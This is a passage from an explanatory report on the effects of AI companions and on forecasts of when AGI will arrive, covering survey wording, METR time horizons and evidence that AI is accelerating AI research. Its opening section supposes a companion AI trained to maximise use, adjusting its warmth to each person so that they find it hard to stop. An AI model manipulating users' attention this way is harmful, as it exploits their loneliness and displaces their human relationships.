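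Improving the AI's memory also had less effect than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference and saw the AI as slightly more of a friend, but it had no measurable effect on their mental health. A month of short conversations is a limited test, though, and memory may matter more after five years, when the AI could recall how someone got through their last bereavement.

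The strongest case for a more capable companion is that it could have better judgement. It could recognise that a user's plan was foolish and explain why in a way the user would accept. It might notice the early signs of a crisis, or help a shy student rehearse an invitation and then encourage them to send it. Current systems can do some of this, but unreliably. An AI with the social understanding of a wise friend could do considerably more good, particularly for people who have no such friend.

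The same understanding would make it better at holding someone's attention. In Kirk's trial, a moderately warm AI attracted people most, and the warmest version put them off. A more skilful system could find the right level of warmth for each person and adjust it as the novelty faded. If a company trained it to maximise use, it would probably be much harder to stop using than any system researchers have tested.

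AI could displace more human contact even if developers removed the flattery and did not design it as a companion. The people in Zhao's experiment lost some human contact because AI was useful, not because it was seductive. AGI would be able to answer more of the questions that people now take to a colleague, a parent or a neighbour, and would usually answer them better.

A more skilled companion would therefore probably do both more good and more harm. The harm from displacing human contact seems more predictable, because it follows from the companion being useful, while much of the benefit depends on developers training the AI to sometimes send its users away. The balance would also differ from person to person. Someone who is housebound and has few visitors has little human contact to lose and could gain a great deal from a better companion. A sociable 15-year-old has much more to lose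 and is still learning how to make friends.

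## When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts circulating at the end of 2026 put AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to the next century. Much of that spread exists because different people were asked different questions in different years, and only some of it reflects disagreement about AI.

### The range

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This could happen before AGI, since a system might be superb at AI research and mediocre at much else. Their forecasts rest largely on new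 estimates of how much AI is speeding up its own development, and for 2027 they assume that nobody deliberately slows the work.

The heads of AI companies expect AGI nearly as soon. By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same forecasting group (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of "two to three years" falls within that period.

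Forecasting platforms give somewhat later dates. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has nearly 2,000 responses to its question about AGI. In February 2026 the combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, also places the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s.

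On 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published.

Broader groups of experts tend to give later dates still. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also forecast the use of companions, asked its members about AGI in its eighth survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results on 2 June 2026. For the largest survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. Some researchers forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the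 survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others forecast when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls the full automation of labour.

| Source | Date asked | Who answered | What has to exist | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
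| 24matins | October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | By April 2025 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI, with no shared definition | Within five years |
| 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | Metaculus users | AI that meets four conditions, including robotic skills | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
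| 80,000 Hours | 2023 | Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | As for Metaculus | About 28% by 2030 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | 33 other superforecasters | As for Metaculus | 25% by 2048 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts | AI that most panelists agree is AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
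| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters | As for LEAP's experts | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Published AI researchers | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Published AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it does.

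To count as AGI, a system must exceed the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Online tutoring is a mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI in this sense would do most of a tutor's job better than nearly all human tutors. It would not necessarily be affordable for everyone. Human GRE tutoring cost $75 a session in *StudentBench*, and an AI tutor could cost $375 a session to run and still meet the definition.

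The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These later figures leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so the overall chances are lower:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

On these figures AGI becomes as likely as not in about 2057, seven years after the date in the institute's own summary.

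The chance by the end of 2036, ten years from now, must be below 20%. If the probability is spread evenly between the survey and the end of 2039, the chance by then is about 16%. It would be lower if the experts considered the later years of that period more likely, as people who expect gradual progress usually do.

This calculation is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the experts' overall chances. Suppose three experts give chances of 95%, 80% and 40% that AGI will come before 2100. If it does, they give chances of 60%, 10% and 25%, respectively, that it will come by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 57%, 8% and 10%, with a median of 10% and an average of 25%. The true median for LEAP's experts could therefore be noticeably above or below 20%.

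The same experts expect AI to matter a great deal even if AGI is late. LEAP also asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average they gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10, well above their median of about 20% for AGI at about the same date, though averages and medians are not quite comparable. Either many experts think AI could have as much impact as agriculture without being AGI, or their answers to the two questions are inconsistent.

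### One field, two dates

Forecasts can depend heavily on the question. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median date of 2047, while those asked about the full automation of labour gave 2116. All of them came from the same field and answered in the same month.

The ten-year answer also depends on which question researchers were asked. For HLMI, 80,000 Hours puts the 25% point at about 2032, and linear interpolation to 50% in 2047 gives roughly 32% by 2036. For the full automation of labour, the chance doesn't reach 10% until 2037. People can therefore cite the same survey for a chance of AGI by 2036 of nearly one in three or of less than one in ten.

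The gap between the forecasts for automating every task and every occupation is hard to explain, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date for occupations by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully.

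The survey's wording counts against the explanations based on deployment and on priests, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. Respondents may not have followed those instructions. The word "occupation" may also have prompted them to picture the single job that would be automated last.

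Another pair of answers is just as hard to reconcile. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Yet the HLMI forecasts implied a 25% chance that machines could do every task, including all of an AI researcher's, by about 2032. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the survey "full of contradictions".

A single date from the survey also depends on its analysts' choices. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and 50% by another. The analysts had to choose how to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated the questions on tasks and occupations as two measurements of the same thing. His combined forecast is a 20% chance by 2048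 and an 80% chance by 2103. He reports a range because a single median year would seem misleadingly precise, and the 55-year range more fairly represents what the respondents believed.

The survey is still good evidence that in 2023 many researchers took AGI within a couple of decades seriously. But anyone who cites 2047 as the field's forecast has chosen one of two questions, and the forecast from the other is 69 years later.

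### The dispute over LEAP's wording

LEAP's critics have focused on a question from its first survey, in 2025. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each at that date as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

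The share of the panel that will choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress, as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, but the most likely share is 10%, because progress probably won't be rapid. The expert could sensibly answer 26% or 10%, depending on how the institute scores the forecasts, and neither is the 20% that readers want to know. At least one panelist has said that he misread the question, and titotal suspects that others did too.

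*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already objected to the scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post called this AGI or nearly AGI, and complained that panelists had no way to reject all three scenarios. If the lowest option on a scale is high, people may raise their expectations.

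The institute corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as a share of panelists, but defended the basic approach. It argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question could never be scored, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the panel separates a forecaster's personal stubbornness from what well-informed people are likely to conclude, and that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. On the scenarios, a member of the LEAP team replied that "best matching" allows for progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

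The correction was necessary, and Karger makes a good point about scoring. The best solution is probably titotal's, which is to ask people directly what they believe and then ask a separate question that can be scored.

The AGI question in the eighth survey is better, because the answer is a probability rather than a share of votes. But it still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2100, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the panelists will never agree it has, would answer 80%. The panel might also take years to agree after a qualifying system appears, which would make the forecast dates later. Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" in September 2026, and the argument over what he meant, suggest that agreement could be slow.

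The Forecasting Research Institute also describes the question inconsistently. The definition given to panelists refers to the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote to the results refers to "top human performance". That is a considerably higher standard, so readers who rely on the footnote will think the experts were more optimistic than they were.

Question format can change other forecasts enormously. The same forum post cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The LEAP team member replied that this problem is specific to measuring very low probabilities. That is probably right, and AGI forecasts are unlikely to vary nearly as much. Still, the 69-year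 gap in the AI Impacts survey shows that they can vary enough to change the answer to the ten-year question.

### Who answers

Every group of forecasters is selected in some way, often one that favours a particular answer. People who think AGI is near are more likely to found AI companies, and founders need to attract investors. But they also see new systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours expects progress to be slower than company leaders predict, though perhaps by only a few years.

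Members of the AI Futures Project have less commercial interest in their forecasts, but they chose to work on the possibility of very rapid progress. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who answer the AGI question seem to be unusually interested in AI.

Surveying published researchers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks had ignored the invitation. That would most obviously distort the survey's findings on risk, but it could also distort its forecast dates, because people who see little risk may expect slower progress. Publishing papers on one kind of algorithm also does little to prepare researchers to predict the progress of a whole field.

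Superforecasters have excellent records, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two, but many know little about AI. Nobody has a record of forecasting events like AGI, so it is uncertain how well their skill carries over.

One comparison in the table helps show how much the choice of forecasters matters. Using Metaculus's definition, the 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while the Samotsvety team in 2023 gave about 28% by 2030. Because both used the same definition, it can't explain the gap of about 18 years. The timing of the forecasts explains some of it, because ChatGPT appeared between them and Samotsvety's own 2022 forecast had put AGI considerably later. Both groups were superforecasters, but Samotsvety's members had spent much more time on AI. The rest of the gap presumably reflects that knowledge of AI, or the enthusiasm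 that leads people to acquire it, and the comparison can't separate the two.

Groups selected in different ways sometimes give similar forecasts. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same AGI question in the same weeks, and their median forecasts were only three years apart. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year, only modestly above the usual official and private forecasts. So even employees of AI companies did not typically expect AI to transform the economy within a few years.

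### How quickly forecasts go out of date

The AI Impacts figures come from answers that researchers gave in October 2023. The journal version of the survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, did not appear until 2025, and a review published in April 2026 still called it the most recent large-scale survey of experts.

These forecasts can change quickly. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. The rounds were only 14 months apart and used mostly identical questions. The sample had changed, from 738 people who published at two venues to 2,778 from six, but the release of ChatGPT between the rounds is the more obvious explanation.

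AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in its December 2024 round but released the results only in September 2026, when they were already badly dated. The researchers' median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

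LEAP's forecasts are much more recent, but they also predate the advances of autumn 2026. One measure of AI progress doubled while the survey was open. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. It rose to three hours and six minutes on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

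LEAP's panelists may revise their forecasts less than the news would suggest, though. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, a period of rapid progress, experts' average forecast for AI's rating on Silver's ten-level scale rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. About three quarters of all panelists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Superforecasters revised theirs by about twice as much as experts did.

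Suppose, for illustration, that the forecasts of LEAP's experts shifted as much in the autumn of 2026 as those of the AI Impacts respondents did in the year of ChatGPT's release. Their median year for AGI, if it comes this century, would move 13 years earlier, to 2037. The overall chance of AGI by then would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, compared with less than 20% on the figures they gave in the spring. A shift of even a few years changes the ten-year forecast a lot because the deadline falls in the early part of the experts' range.

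Forecasters who follow AI most closely have revised their dates within months. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027. It is reasonable to revise a forecast this quickly when the evidence changes, but the November forecast could change too.

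Forecasts of AGI sometimes move further away. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020 and has since fallen sharply, but it rose by two years in the year to February 2026.

### The disagreement that remains

Some apparent disagreements, such as the one between Brockman and Hassabis, may come from different definitions of AGI. A forecaster can also name one year as the most likely and another as the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues set their scenario in 2027 because it was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. This happens whenever a forecast has a long tail of later years. If 2027 has a 15% chance and each later year a little less, 2027 is the most likely single year even though AGI will probably come after it.

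LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project, by contrast, do disagree. Lifland and colleagues define their more advanced system as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is a harder test than LEAP's 90th percentile, yet they think it could well be met before 2028. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance that AI would pass the easier test by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, and its forecast had to allow for regulation and delays in reaching agreement. But even if its dates were 13 years earlier, its chance of AGI by 2037 would be about the same as the chance Lifland and colleagues give of AI meeting their harder test before 2028.

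Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a reader who knew which expert to believe would therefore still face a wide range of dates.

Erdil and the AI Futures Project are closer than their headline dates suggest, because both take very early AGI seriously. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance of a similar system before 2028. The two forecasts date from the same month, so neither side had newer information. Their probabilities differ by a factor of about two or three, mainly because they disagree about how much AI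 can speed up its own development.

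## Why do some forecasters expect AGI within a few years?

Forecasters who expect AGI before about 2030 reason mostly from trends. AI systems improved at a fairly steady rate for years, and the rate seems to have risen since about 2024. AI now does part of the work of improving AI, which could raise the rate again. If this is all correct, AGI may be only a few years away. The argument depends on measuring capability, and the best-known measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

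### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines an AI's "time horizon" as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses this measure because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, and because the time a task took human experts was a good predictor of whether an AI would succeed at it.

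METR times people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time, *p* is the AI's chance of success, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit that AI's results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose that factor is two, and that a model has even odds on eight-hour tasks. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on two-hour tasks. This model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. These horizons measure human time, and the AI itself may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

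In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Growth had sped up on both the old and new sets. Part of the speed-up came from the new tasks, because on the old set the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024, rather than every 89.

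### From three hours to a month

In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so the horizon has to double 5.75 times before AI can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

| Doubling time | Period with roughly this trend | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Since 2024 | 17 | October 2027 |
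| 4 months | Since 2023 | 23 | April 2028 |
| 7 months | Since 2019 | 40 | September 2029 |

This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which METR used for its trends. At any of the three rates, AI would be doing month-long software projects well before the end of 2036.

The starting figure is uncertain, partly because METR had timed human experts on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

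Errors in the human times affect the forecast dates less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

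*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the 26 AI models it covered. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's 50% horizon was under four minutes, at the start of this easier range, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour, past the end of it, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may reflect how little difficulty increases within the range. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, so the problem affects the choice of doubling time more than the extrapolation from 3.1 hours.

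### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, with clear instructions and a way to score the result. Developers can train AI on such work by reinforcement learning, in which a computer checks each attempt and the training makes the AI more likely to repeat what succeeded. This is harder when success is difficult to define or slow to appear.

METR has started to test the difference with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

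AI agents' success on real work can differ widely from their success on benchmarks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR had found 80% success on benchmark tasks of about the same length five months earlier, though with another company's model.

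These figures come entirely from OpenAI's internal data, and staff chose which tasks to give the agents. If staff learned to pick tasks that suit AI, success rates would rise even if the models did not improve. If staff chose harder tasks as the models improved, the figures would understate progress.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, AI would reach month-long real tasks in December 2029, 20 months later than the four-month row of the table implies. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

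This is a good reason to distrust the headline horizons, but a weaker reason to expect AI research to stay slow. An agent that finishes half of its tasks unaided still saves its users a lot of time, and a researcher can correct it partway through some of the tasks it would otherwise fail.

Nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI, either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon would guarantee even full automation of coding. An AI might complete month-long software projects and still be unable to judge which project is worth doing. The extrapolation is best read as a forecast of one important skill.

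### AI that improves AI

Software skills matter more than other skills for these forecasts because AI research is largely software work. Researchers think of a better training method, write the code, run an experiment and keep what works. The resulting model helps them do this faster, so the next model arrives sooner. AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI.

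A large speed-up at one stage of this loop produces a much smaller one overall. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, AI progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from using more computing power and data to train the models.

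Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ran this reasoning backwards, asking how much AI must speed up researchers if it has doubled the overall rate of progress. Suppose that better algorithms supply 60% of normal progress. To double the total with no faster growth in computing power, the algorithmic part must rise from 0.6 to 1.6, which is 2.7 times its old rate. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

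rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing power).

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labour must increase about sevenfold (2.7 squared). Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, so a company has to keep adding labour just to maintain the faster pace. A tenfold speed-up in labour is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

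Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The match only weakly supports her estimate, because her assumptions also allow much higher or lower figures and people judge their own speed poorly. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely.

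The loop keeps accelerating progress if each improvement in AI adds more research labour than the next one requires, but progress slows again if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the labour AI adds. Sceptics expect shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks to slow it too.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most influential evidence that the loop has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

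The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews with staff there and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

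The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

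METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR's judgement is still more credible than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the evidence and disclosed how much was missing.

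The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training, but a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, since the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it.

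This would also help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration when it included every developer. The public data fit both accounts, because under either one Anthropic's rate would double and stay higher. But a one-off gain from a training method should then leave the rate at its new level, while AI that does more and more of the research should keep raising it.

### How much faster are the researchers?

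Other evidence points to a substantial speed-up among researchers, though most of it is self-reported. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. People may gain more speed than value if they use AI for extra work that matters less. METR (2026) also criticised a survey of Anthropic's own staff that month, partly for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

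Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that researchers were getting more than twice as much done. But he assumed that a line of code was as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it.

Randomised trials, which should settle how much AI helps developers, have become difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to join its study because they did not want to work without AI. This excluded the people who value AI most, so the study probably underestimated AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

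METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot, avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The difference is large, but it comes from a single task whose result a computer can time, and the pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

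### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI provides another sign of acceleration. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining, before training it to solve problems or follow instructions. A model's perplexity is 2 if it always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half, and 4 if it always gives it a quarter. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction.

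In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models on text from its own code that it had kept out of their training. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and said publishing it was worthwhile even though it gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

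In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

OpenAI made the measurements, and METR only analysed them. The steeper line also depends on a few models released since February. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require AI to have contributed, although it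 could have.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a finished model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it excludes the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling much faster but two broader capability indices showed no similar change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output. Until someone explains the mismatch, the sevenfold figure is better evidence of a change in OpenAI's pretraining than of a sevenfold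 acceleration in AI.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project combines many of these measurements in a computer model that estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher and then AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is the milestone closest to AGI.

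The model originally dated the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August 2026 its authors added two alternatives, company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method, which they prefer, needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the authors subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a constant rate:

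months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the present uplift. METR's trial suggested 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff survey in April averaged 4. Changing the assumed uplift from 2 to 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and changing it to 4 moves the date to September 2027. The doubling time also depends on staff surveys, which showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend and partly because he gave weight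 to researchers who thought growth was slower.

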